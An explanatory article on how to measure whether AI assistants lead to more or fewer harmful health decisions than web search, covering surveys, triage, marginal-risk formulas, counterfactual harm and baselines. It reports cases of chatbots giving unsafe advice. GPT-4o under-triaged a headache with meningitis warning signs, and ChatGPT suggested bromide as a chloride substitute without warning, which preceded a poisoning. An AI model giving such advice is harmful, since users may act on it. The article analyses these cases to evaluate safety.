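# Measuring whether AI assistants make health decisions more or less harmful than web search does

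## How people use search engines and assistants for health questions

Online health information seeking means using the internet to answer a question about one's own or someone else's health, such as what a symptom might mean or whether it needs a doctor. For two decades most people did this with a search engine such as Google. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many have asked the same questions of AI assistants, which also include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. An AI assistant is a conversational program that runs on a large language model. The model has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. The answers people read can affect their decisions, as when someone with chest pain stays at home after reading that it is probably indigestion, or calls an ambulance after reading that it could be a heart attack. Researchers therefore want to know whether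 people make more or fewer harmful decisions with an assistant than they would have made with a search engine.

### How many people ask, and what they ask

The largest usage figure is from OpenAI's product announcement of 23 July, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which reports that more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health-related questions every week. The company's figure in January was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI was still giving that number on 18 June, so part of the increase may reflect when the company updated its count. The total also covers much more than questions about symptoms. OpenAI's examples include understanding a lab result, preparing for an appointment and building a healthier routine, and the announcement gives no separate figure for people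 deciding whether to seek care.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from late June. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. These are the two uses where a wrong answer can lead most directly to a wrong decision. Other common uses, such as learning more about a doctor's diagnosis (22%) or understanding lab results (20%), usually come after some contact with a clinician. In OpenAI's own survey, reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), three in five US adults used AI for their health or healthcare within three months, a much higher share than in the independent polls.

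More people look for health information through search engines than through AI tools. In a February and March poll of 1,343 adults by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, 68% had used a search engine for this in the past year, 32% had used AI tools and 80% had asked a health professional. YouGov found in July 2026 that 24% of Americans turn first to a search engine, 22% to a professional and 8% to an AI tool.

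Search engines and assistants overlap, because search engines now often show an AI-written summary above their links. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a late-2025 Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 61% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT and 55% had used AI inside a web search.

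Most people seem to use the tools alongside medical care. KFF found that 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. But 14% of the recent users in the Gallup survey said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past month. Some of those visits would have been unnecessary, but a survey cannot show which ones.

### What each tool does with a question

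A search engine matches the words a person types against an index of web pages and returns a ranked list of links, each with a title and a short extract. The person chooses which pages to open and read, and often searches again with different terms. They have to combine what the pages say and work out whether any of it fits the case at hand themselves.

An assistant takes a message in ordinary sentences and composes a single reply. Many assistants can also search the web and include the results in the answer, sometimes with links. The reply may include a question, and the person can add details or push back, with each new reply drawing on the conversation so far. The model now does most of the selecting and combining that the reader used to do. In *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026), Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego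 Health, described AI tools as "a better entry portal into web search" because people get a summary and don't have to comb through 10 to 30 links. But a reader who never sees the links may also never see that the sources disagree.

People move between search engines and assistants. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) watched 27 people aged 19 to 80 look up health questions on Google, ChatGPT and the voice assistant Alexa while describing what they were doing. Each person researched whether the herb St John's wort treats depression, and then a question of their own. Participants liked ChatGPT for its clarity and speed, and some used it to find better keywords. Several relied on it while doubting its accuracy. The sample is small, and the sessions took place in 2024, mostly with ChatGPT 3.5, so the study is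 a better guide to habits than to the quality of today's answers.

### One headache, two routes

Nadia, a hypothetical 44-year-old, has had migraines before. One evening a severe headache comes on within a minute. Her neck is stiff and light hurts her eyes. These symptoms can mean bleeding around the brain or meningitis, so she needs emergency care at once. Whether she uses a search engine or an AI assistant, errors can occur at four points.

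Someone who types "bad headache stiff neck" into a search box leaves out how suddenly the pain began. An assistant gives them room for a fuller account, but they may not know that the suddenness matters. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a 2026 New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes a very similar case from a randomised trial by University of Oxford researchers. Two participants with the same written case described it to GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT. One mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and the reply suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and was told to go to the emergency room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," said Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author. Unlike a list of links,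 an assistant can ask about missing details. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version, but that ratio doesn't show how often they ask.

The search engine may rank two pages about migraine above the hospital page that lists warning signs, but Nadia can still scroll down to it. The assistant gives her only one answer, so if it is wrong, she sees no other result that contradicts it. The milder GPT-4o reply is an example. The wording of the question does not fully excuse that reply, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and pain from light is already a warning sign of meningitis.

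Nadia's search results mention both migraine and meningitis. She stops reading at migraine because it is familiar and also makes light painful. An assistant might correctly list several causes and advise urgent care, but she might remember only the first cause, or take a calm tone to mean she is fine.

What a person does may not match what she understood. She may understand that she should go to hospital but decide to wait until morning because it is ten at night and she is worried about the bill. Or she may accept a wrong answer, but her sister happens to phone and calls an ambulance anyway.

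Because of these later steps, the quality of an answer does not fully determine the quality of the decision. A researcher who grades only the text Nadia got back has not examined the other steps.

### Terms from medicine and study design

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. The options range from self-care at home, through a pharmacist or a routine appointment, to an emergency department or an ambulance. Under-triage means choosing care that is less urgent than the case requires, as when Nadia goes to bed. Over-triage means choosing care that is more urgent than necessary, as when someone with an ordinary tension headache calls an ambulance. Under-triage can kill, while over-triage costs money, causes worry and fills emergency departments. Evaluators need both rates to judge a tool, because one that sent every user to hospital would never under-triage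 anyone.

Nadia's story is a vignette, a short written case that stands in for a real patient. Doctors agree on the right answer beforehand, and researchers check whether a person or a model reaches it. Vignettes let everyone face the same case, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Their weakness is that the participants are not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people may interact with chatbots differently when the health problem is their own.

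Random assignment means that chance decides which participants use which tool. Without it, a comparison mostly shows what kinds of people prefer each tool. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over, and 48% of upper-income adults did, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. If chatbot users turned out to be healthier than people who search, their age and income could explain the difference. Random assignment makes large groups alike on average in age, income and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a difference in their decisions to the tool.

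A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. KFF's figure of 32% has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, which gives an interval from 29% to 35%. By the usual convention this is a 95% interval, meaning that if KFF ran the same poll many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 would contain the true share. Only 407 of those polled had asked AI about their physical health, and a smaller group gives a wider interval, so the margin on the 58% who followed up with a provider is 6 points, for an interval from 52% to 64%. These intervals cover only chance in sampling, not errors from people who misremember or misread the question.

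A difference between two groups also has a margin of error. Suppose that in a trial, 45% of 1,000 people using an assistant choose the right level of care, compared with 42% of 1,000 people using a search engine. The difference is 3 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 point in favour of search to about 7 points in favour of the assistant. Because that range includes zero, the trial has not shown that either tool is better. Nor has it shown that they are equally good, because a real advantage of 5 points for the assistant would also fit the data.

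### What clinicians and researchers disagree about

Singh's view that assistants are an improved form of search has support from the companies that make them. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which physicians wrote answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users received from May 2026, above those from physicians and older models. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and asked for missing context more often. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the panel judged written answers that no patient had acted on. Still, the results are evidence that the written answers have become good and that findings about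 GPT-4o may not hold for later models.

Another argument for AI assistants is that they can give health information to people who have trouble getting care. In the KFF poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% (38% of those under 30) said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Without AI, some of these people would have had only a search engine or nothing.

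Critics worry that AI advice is inconsistent and that a confident, well-written reply looks the same whether it is right or wrong. For *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, the journalist Fowler picked a dozen real ChatGPT conversations about medical problems and had a doctor score them. The scores varied as widely as the headline suggests, and Fowler complained that users find it hard to tell the good advice from the bad. A dozen hand-picked conversations cannot show how often bad advice occurs. In the Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said that AI had given them advice they believed to be unsafe, but that figure leaves out any unsafe advice that people failed to recognise. The Oxford researchers found that small changes in wording reversed the recommendation in the case of the two headaches. They also found that people using chatbots chose no better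 than people using their usual methods, mainly Google.

Few of those involved hold either view without qualification. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, told Swenson and Sanders that he loves it when patients arrive with better questions after using AI, and that AI is "an assistant but not an expert".

Part of the disagreement arises because Mukkamala compares assistants with a physician, while Singh compares them with a page of links. OpenAI describes the case of Ayrin Santoso in San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost her vision. The family blamed fatigue, but when Santoso entered the symptoms into ChatGPT, it warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. A reading confirmed the high blood pressure, and her mother went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. The assistant helped a great deal compared with the family's first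 guess, but whether it helped more than a search engine would have is unknown, because a search for "sudden vision loss" might have turned up the same warning.

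## What marginal health risk is

Marginal risk is the expected harm when people use an assistant minus the expected harm under a stated baseline, such as looking the question up on the web. If the result is negative, people come to less harm with the assistant. The Santoso family's story does not show how much difference the assistant made.

The idea is already established in AI policy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses it to assess how much danger AI models that anyone can download add to what existing technology makes possible. A model adds no new risk by repeating biological facts from Wikipedia, but it does if it lets amateurs produce fake sexual images of a particular person. The paper reviews seven earlier analyses of misuse and finds six of them incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not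 systematically compare models with a baseline. The same comparison applies to health questions, although the person asking is usually also the person at risk. Bad advice from an assistant adds no risk for someone who would have read and followed the same advice on a website.

### The formula

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. For one person and one possible harm, marginal risk is therefore the severity multiplied by the change in probability. Adding this up over all harms and all users gives the total:

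R = Σᵢ Σₕ sₕ × (pᵢₕ − qᵢₕ)

Here i stands for each user and h for each harm. The severity of harm h is sₕ, the probability that user i suffers it with the assistant is pᵢₕ, and the probability under the baseline is qᵢₕ. Suppose someone with Nadia's symptoms has a 10% chance of staying at home after using an assistant and a 15% chance after searching the web. The difference is −5 percentage points, which the formula multiplies by the severity of going untreated.

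The sum has to include over-triage as well as under-triage. An unnecessary emergency visit costs money, adds to crowding, and can lead to tests that carry their own risks. Needless worry is a harm even if the person never sees a doctor. The following figures are invented; severity is in points, and cases are per 1,000 users.

| Harm | Severity | Cases with search | Cases with assistant | Contribution to marginal risk |
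|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency treated too late | 100 | 4 | 3 | −100 |
| Unnecessary emergency visit | 5 | 60 | 75 | +75 |
| Needless worry without a visit | 1 | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| Total | | | | −45 |

The assistant is ahead by 45 points. The 5 points for an unnecessary visit already include the bill and the worry that goes with it, so adding those as separate harms would count them twice.

The probabilities in the formula take other safeguards into account. A pharmacist may catch a mistake, or a relative may insist on calling an ambulance, as Nadia's sister did. These safeguards also exist under the baseline, but they may be more or less effective there. Someone who has read three conflicting websites may be more inclined to ask a pharmacist than someone who has received one confident answer from an assistant.

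Some effects take longer to appear. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, suggest that people who get used to neat summaries may become worse at recognising unreliable sources. Their later decisions would then be worse even if they went back to ordinary search. An estimate that stops at the end of one conversation misses this effect, which is why Koessler and colleagues want the period and the kinds of indirect effect that an estimate covers to be stated in advance.

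### Error rates, total harm and relative risk

An error rate is the share of answers or decisions that are wrong. In the table, assistant users make 78 triage errors per 1,000 and search users make 64, but assistant users face less expected harm. This is because one late emergency is weighted as heavily as 20 unnecessary visits, and the assistant prevents one late emergency while adding 15 unnecessary visits. An error rate counts all these mistakes equally. If it covers only the assistant, it also can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes without the assistant.

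Total harm is all the harm that happens to people who use the assistant. It includes all three late emergencies in the table, even though search users had four. Koessler and colleagues borrow the "but-for" test from law to separate harm a model causes from harm that follows the use of a model. Under this test, a model causes a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. Newspaper reports of people who followed bad advice from a chatbot add to the known total, but they rarely contain enough detail to apply the test.

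Total harm still matters, because a marginal risk of zero does not make a tool safe. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often compare AI with existing systems that nobody formally certified, so they can claim only that the AI is "no worse than baseline". If web search sends many people to the wrong level of care, an assistant that sends just as many still passes this comparison.

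Relative risk expresses the change as a proportion of the baseline. Koessler and colleagues argue for absolute differences instead, because the same percentage rise means far more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. In the invented figures, late emergencies fall by 25% with the assistant and unnecessary emergency visits rise by 25%, so the two changes appear to balance. But in absolute terms, there is one fewer late emergency and 15 more unnecessary visits per 1,000 users. Across 10 million users, that would mean 10,000 fewer late emergencies and 150,000 more unnecessary visits. Weighting these outcomes by severity or cost requires either the absolute numbers or the percentages with their baselines.

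### Net effect and gross harm

The formula gives a net effect, in which benefits offset harms. Gross harm is the harm before subtracting the benefits. Suppose, in another invented example, that 1,000 people write down what they would do about a symptom, use a tool, and then decide again. The tool fixes a decision by changing it from wrong to right, and spoils one by changing it from right to wrong.

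| | Mended | Spoiled | Net | Score if a spoiled decision counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60 | 50 | +10 | −90 |
| Assistant | 110 | 80 | +30 | −130 |

The assistant mends 50 more decisions than search does but also spoils 30 more, so its net count is 20 higher. If a spoiled decision weighs three times as much as a mended one, search scores 40 higher. The ranking changes at a weight of about 1.67. At a weight of three, both tools also score below zero, so these people would have done better to keep their first decision and use neither.

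The weighted scores measure more than the formula does. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people start with a wrong decision, and that 390 are wrong after searching and 370 after using the assistant. If every wrong decision is equally severe, marginal risk depends only on the 390 and the 370, not on whether a decision was wrong from the start or the tool changed it from right to wrong.

The 80 spoiled decisions also don't show how many people the assistant harms compared with search, since search would have spoiled some of the same ones. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even a randomised experiment can generally give only a range for that number, because researchers never see the same person's outcome under both options. In the example, 610 people decide correctly after searching and 630 after using the assistant. This would happen if the assistant helped 20 people and harmed nobody.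 It would also happen if all 370 people who end up wrong with the assistant would have been right with search, and the assistant helped 390 others.

Information about people before they use the tool can narrow the range, and here the researchers know everyone's first decision. Of the 600 people who start out right, 550 are still right after searching and 520 after using the assistant. At least 30 of them must therefore do worse with the assistant than with search, and at most 80 can, because only 80 are wrong after using the assistant. Of the 400 who start out wrong, at most 60 can do worse with the assistant, because only 60 would be right after searching. By this calculation, which follows Kallus, the assistant leaves between 30 and 140 people worse off than search would have. Without the first decisions, the range would be 0 to 370. Recording first decisions as well as final ones can therefore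 give a much more precise estimate of gross harm.

### Why a spoiled decision might weigh more

A weight of three might be justified because spoiled decisions have worse consequences. For example, the assistant might mostly mend over-triage, by persuading people with tension headaches to stay home, and mostly spoil decisions by keeping people with emergencies at home. In that case, the weight reflects severity and belongs in sₕ. Evaluators can check this by looking at which cases each tool mends and spoils.

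Another reason is that many people think causing a harm is morally worse than failing to prevent an equal one, as in the medical maxim "first, do no harm". In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. The net effect is the same, since 80% survive with either treatment, but the second kills some patients who would have lived without it (10% of all patients). Doctors prefer the first treatment, which never kills. To express this preference, the paper multiplies harm by 1 + λ, where λ is the decision-maker's "harm aversion". When λ is 0, only the net effect counts, and a weight of three means a λ of 2.

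*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows that such a weight can lead to an absurd choice. A player can swap a gun that has a one-in-six chance of killing him for one that has a one-in-seven chance. If the outcomes are independent, there are 42 equally likely combinations. In 6 of them the swap saves a player who would have died, and in 5 it kills one who would have lived. If a death caused counts twice as much as a death prevented, the swap scores 6 minus 10, or −4, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

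Their solution depends on what determines who dies. In the gun case, it is pure chance, so they work out each player's odds, which improve with the swap, before applying the extra weight. They contrast this with a case involving two snakebite antidotes. One fails in the one-sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the one-seventh who have a different genetic condition. The proportions are the same as in the gun case, but switching antidotes kills particular people whom the old one would have saved, and someone might reasonably give their deaths extra weight.

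Health decisions that an assistant makes worse could be of either kind. If the assistant gives good and bad answers at random to the same message, its users are like the players, and a lower chance of harm is better for all of them. If it regularly misleads people who forget to mention that a headache came on suddenly, those people are more like the patients with the genetic condition. In practice, both probably happen. Asking an assistant the same question many times would show how much of the variation in its answers is due to chance.

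*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends the extra weight with a courtroom example that uses the roulette numbers. With cash bail, 86% of arrestees commit no new crime before trial, compared with 83% if the judge releases them without it. Bail prevents some rearrests and causes others, and a judge might still choose release because the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm by coercion. The paper proves that such preferences are consistent as long as they cover both what happened and what would have happened under the other choice. The proof does not show that three is the right weight, and the paper accepts that reasonable people facing the same decision may choose different weights.

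### Who sets the weights

The choice of severities can decide the result. If an unnecessary emergency visit counts for 10 points instead of 5, the total in the first table changes from −45 to +30, and search becomes the safer tool. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three invented options for tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep a dormant infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with a highly drug-resistant form. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth completely and leave the rest with a less resistant form. Under one set of values for these outcomes, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment last. Another set reverses this ranking, although both sets put the outcomes themselves in the same order from best to worst.

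Health economists already use quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life, to compare different outcomes on one scale. Patients seem the natural people to judge how bad an outcome is, since they live with it, but they may not consider the effects on others, such as the insurer who pays for an unnecessary visit or the people who wait longer because of it. Someone with no savings may also fear a hospital bill far more than someone with good insurance, so an average of their values would not represent either person.

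Developers know their products best but benefit from a favorable result. Koessler and colleagues, who write about large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, warn that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that a risk is acceptable. They want limits fixed in advance and think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them, possibly after public consultation. A company that chooses how to score its own health assistant has the same conflict of interest. Even without an agreed weight, researchers can report mended and spoiled decisions separately, along with the weight at which the ranking changes. A reader who thinks a spoiled decision is twice as bad as a mended one is good can see that the assistant in the example ranks lower.

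### Whether one person's benefit can offset another's harm

Adding up harms across users assumes that a gain for one person can make up for a loss to another. The best argument for this assumption is that people choose a tool before they know how it will turn out for them. In the example, people whose first decision is wrong do better with the assistant, and people whose first decision is right do better with search. People can't use this to choose a tool, because those whose first decision is wrong usually think it is right. If they have no other clue about which group they are in, and all mistakes are equally bad, the assistant gives each of them a better chance of ending up with the right decision.

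That argument fails when we can predict who will be worse off. If most of the 80 spoiled decisions belonged to people over 75, or to people writing in a second language, they would have good reason to reject a tool that helps everyone else at their expense. Koessler and colleagues note that oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter limits on risk near schools, hospitals and prisons. An evaluator can similarly calculate marginal risk for each group and advise some groups to use a different tool.

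An evaluator could count how many people a tool helps and how many it harms, without adding up the sizes of the effects. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) presents one advantage of this method: a large benefit to one group cannot outweigh small harms to the majority. But the method counts a slight annoyance the same as a death, and it can produce circular rankings. In the tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. An evaluator who compared an assistant, a search engine and a telephone helpline in this way might find that each one ranks below another. Expected harm always gives a consistent ranking once the severities are fixed.

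### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago when many sedatives contained bromide. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

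The man had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, was bad for him. He was surprised to find only advice about cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. He read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and for three months he used sodium bromide he had bought online. The doctors think ChatGPT's answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning.

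The harm was severe and followed the use of an assistant, so the case belongs in any count of total harm. Whether it is also marginal harm depends on what he would have done with a search engine. The case report gives some evidence that ChatGPT made a difference. He had already read about salt and found nothing on replacing chloride, so the suggestion of bromide may well have been new to him. Eichenberger and colleagues also put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, and the reply included bromide. It mentioned that context matters but contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

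Other details suggest that he might have come to harm anyway. He distilled his own water, lived on an extremely restrictive diet and was determined to experiment on himself. People also poisoned themselves with the help of the internet before ChatGPT existed. *Quality of Online Pharmacies and Websites Selling Prescription Drugs* found 12 papers on cases of patients who had obtained prescription drugs online. One describes a 56-year-old woman whose abuse of thyroid hormone became life-threatening after she found unconventional health advice and the drug on the internet.

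An investigator would first need the exact conversation to decide the question, but the doctors never saw it and could not establish whether the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. If he asked what can replace chloride in cleaning, the reply was not dietary advice, but if he said he wanted to eat the substitute, it was a dangerous failure.

The investigator would also need to know what the man would have typed into a search engine and what it would have returned at the time. A search for "salt substitute" would probably have led to potassium chloride, a common substitute that still contains the chloride he was trying to avoid. A search for "what can replace chloride" might have led to a chemistry page that mentioned bromide without a warning, or to one that explained bromide poisoning. The investigator would also need to know whether he would have believed a warning. He had to find a seller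 for the sodium bromide, so he may have come across a warning and ignored it.

Even with all this, the answer would be a probability. Suppose that 10 in 100 people like him would poison themselves after asking ChatGPT, and 4 in 100 after searching. The marginal risk is 6 extra cases per 100 people. Of the 10 who come to harm with ChatGPT, at most 4 would also have come to harm with search, so the chance that any one of them would have avoided harm by searching instead is at least 60%. Richens and colleagues call this chance the probability of necessity. A single case report gives neither rate. It also cannot show how many people dropped a similar plan after asking an assistant, because case reports cover only the poisonings that happened.

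OpenAI responded to the case by pointing to its terms, which say that its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment (Live Science, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). A disclaimer lowers marginal risk only if it changes what people do. Changes to the answers probably matter more. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, and none repeated the bromide mistake (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*). Illingworth considered the answers good but incomplete, and omissions are harder for a reader to notice than mistakes.

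## Choosing what to compare the assistant with

To decide whether ChatGPT caused the man to poison himself with bromide, an investigator would have to work out what he would have done without it. A researcher who wants to measure the marginal risk for millions of users has the same problem. Without the assistant, some would have searched the web, some would have phoned a doctor and others would have done nothing. Each alternative is a possible baseline, and an assistant can be safer than one and more dangerous than another.

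### Seven possible baselines

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No help | Does the assistant improve on people's own judgement? |
| Web search with links only | How does asking an AI compare with reading web pages? |
| Web search with AI summaries | Would someone about to search today do better to open an assistant? |
| Whatever people usually use | What difference does the assistant make to people's actual habits? |
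| Symptom checker | Is a general-purpose assistant safer than software made for triage? |
| Nurse line or doctor | What do people lose if they ask an assistant instead of a professional? |
| Earlier assistant | Did an update make the product safer? |

People with no help rely on what they already know. Including them also helps researchers interpret a result in which assistant users and search users decide equally well. Both tools may have helped, or the cases may have been too easy or too hard for either tool to make a difference. *Through the looking glass* describes the same problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Such a trial can succeed just because it could not detect a difference. The European Medicines Agency has therefore suggested adding a placebo group where possible. Withholding a proven drug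 can be unethical, but nobody goes untreated in a study that uses vignettes, so researchers can easily include a no-help group.

Comparing the assistant with a links-only search separates the effect of AI from the effect of looking something up, but such searches are becoming artificial as AI summaries spread. If researchers leave the summaries in, both groups read AI-written text, which may hide a difference between AI and web pages. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* shows the effect of similar mixing: if 10% of participants cross over to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a worse treatment "no worse" can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. But if the study is meant to help people choose between an assistant and a search engine, the summaries belong in the baseline because they are part of what a search engine offers.

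Letting people use whatever they usually use comes closest to real life, but the result then depends on where and when the study takes place. The Oxford trial used this baseline, and most of its participants used Google. People working through a written case on a screen are also unlikely to phone their doctor about it, so they tend to use only their usual online tools.

A symptom checker is a program that asks set questions and returns possible causes or a recommended level of care. It is a sensible baseline for a health service deciding which tool to put on its website.

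A nurse or doctor is a higher standard of comparison, but only some people can reach one. At ten at night, Nadia might get through to a nurse line but not to her own doctor. Some people in the KFF poll turned to AI because they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, so comparing the assistant with a doctor would mean comparing it with an option they didn't have.

Developers often compare a new model with their previous one, which shows whether an update helped but not whether the previous model was any good. Similarly, *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that we learn little from finding that two new therapies perform equally well if neither has good evidence behind it.

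### How the result depends on what people give up

A substitution share is the fraction of assistant users who would otherwise have used a given alternative. As an invented example, suppose that 3.5% of people come to harm with an assistant, 4% with web search, 6% with no help and 1% with a clinician. Suppose also that two cities each have 1,000 assistant users, and that clinicians are hard to reach in one city and easy to reach in the other.

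| What users would have done | Harm rate | Users, few doctors | Harms | Users, many doctors | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4% | 600 | 24 | 200 | 8 |
| No help | 6% | 250 | 15 | 100 | 6 |
| Clinician | 1% | 150 | 1.5 | 700 | 7 |
| Total without the assistant | | 1,000 | 40.5 | 1,000 | 21 |
| Total with the assistant | 3.5% | 1,000 | 35 | 1,000 | 35 |
| Marginal risk | | | −5.5 | | +14 |

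The assistant prevents 5.5 harms where doctors are scarce and adds 14 where they are plentiful, although its own harm rate is the same in both places. Written as a formula, the marginal risk per user is

a − Σₖ wₖbₖ

where a is the harm rate with the assistant, wₖ is the share of users who would otherwise have used alternative k, and bₖ is the harm rate with that alternative. If the people who would not have seen a clinician always split between search and no help as they do in the city with few doctors, the assistant starts to add harm once the clinician share passes about 30%.

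A study that compared the assistant only with web search would find five fewer harms per 1,000 users in either city. That estimate would be correct for people who would otherwise have searched, but across everyone in the city with many doctors, the assistant would increase harms overall.

The table also uses the same harm rate for everyone who uses the assistant, but people who would otherwise have seen a clinician are probably sicker on average. Suppose that, in the city with few doctors, 12 of the assistant's 35 harms occur among the 150 people who would have seen a clinician, a rate of 8%, compared with 2.7% for everyone else. If these rates held in the city with many doctors, the assistant would lead to about 64 harms instead of 35, and the marginal risk would be +43.

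The substitution shares can also depend on how ill people are. *Use telehealth as needed* studied patients in one US care system who were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It found that remote appointments could fully replace in-person visits for healthier patients, but only for certain purposes, such as monitoring and follow-up, for sicker ones. An evaluator therefore needs separate harm rates and substitution shares for mild and serious cases.

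In the KFF poll, more than half of those who asked AI about their physical health went on to see a provider. If someone would otherwise have searched the web before seeing a doctor, the assistant has replaced only the search. It can still do harm by delaying the visit or changing what the person tells the doctor, but counting this person as having given up a clinician would greatly overstate the risk.

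### Estimating the shares

Assistant users' answers about what they would have done without the assistant are hard to trust, because they never faced that choice. Many also know by then how things turned out, so a woman whose rash cleared up may say she would have ignored it, even if she was worried enough at the time to call a doctor. Some may say they would have seen a doctor because that answer sounds responsible. Asking people just before they open the assistant avoids hindsight, but people often don't do what they plan.

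Polls on which tools people use don't give the shares either. We can estimate them roughly by assuming that, without assistants, their users would spread across the other options in proportion to each option's popularity. If we count only search engines and professionals, YouGov's figures on where Americans turn first imply that 52% of assistant users would use search and 48% would turn to a professional. With the invented harm rates, the assistant would then add about 9 harms per 1,000 users. But this method probably overestimates the share who would turn to a professional, since some people use AI because they can't afford or reach one.

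Health researchers faced a similar problem when patients began consulting doctors by phone and video, because they wanted to know whether these consultations replaced visits or added to them. *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (2017) used insurance claims from more than 300,000 patients to study care for acute respiratory illnesses. It estimated that 12% of the remote consultations replaced visits to other providers and 88% were new use. A Swedish study found that 45% to 46% of young adults' online consultations replaced in-person visits, according to Patient Care Online's *Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine Replaces About Half of In-Person Visits Among Young Adults* (2026). The American Telemedicine Association, an industry body, found that 74% of Medicare patients at nine health systems substituted telehealth for in-person visits, while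 the US Congressional Budget Office has put the figure at 30% (Becker's Hospital Review's *9 health systems*).

These studies cover different patients and services, and they do not all count the same thing, so some of the spread is expected. But the spread is wide enough to reverse a result. Suppose an assistant replaced a clinician for one of these shares of its users, and the rest would have had no help. With the invented harm rates, the assistant would prevent 19 harms per 1,000 users if the clinician share were 12%, but add 12 per 1,000 if it were 74%.

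Researchers can also infer substitution from records. *Short- and intermediate-term impact of DTC telemedicine consultations on subsequent healthcare consumption* used linked registry data on all residents of the Stockholm region in 2018. It matched each telemedicine user with two people who had seen a doctor in person and had a similar diagnosis and background, then compared how much care the two groups used. Care use rose more among the telemedicine users, mostly within a month, which suggests that some online consultations led to further care instead of replacing it. A similar study of assistants would need people's permission to link their chats to their medical records and to their browsing history, which would show whether they searched less. Matching would not remove every difference between people who choose an assistant and people who don't.

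An experiment could solve that problem. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of 2,000 people access to an assistant for several months and compare what the two groups did. Suppose the 1,000 people with access asked it 500 health questions, and made 300 fewer searches and 50 fewer visits to a doctor than the other group. If each question replaced at most one search or visit, then without the assistant people would have searched the web for 60% of the questions, seen a doctor for 10% and sought no help for 30%. The method works only if most people in the other group don't already use an assistant, and people who don't use one are becoming harder to find.

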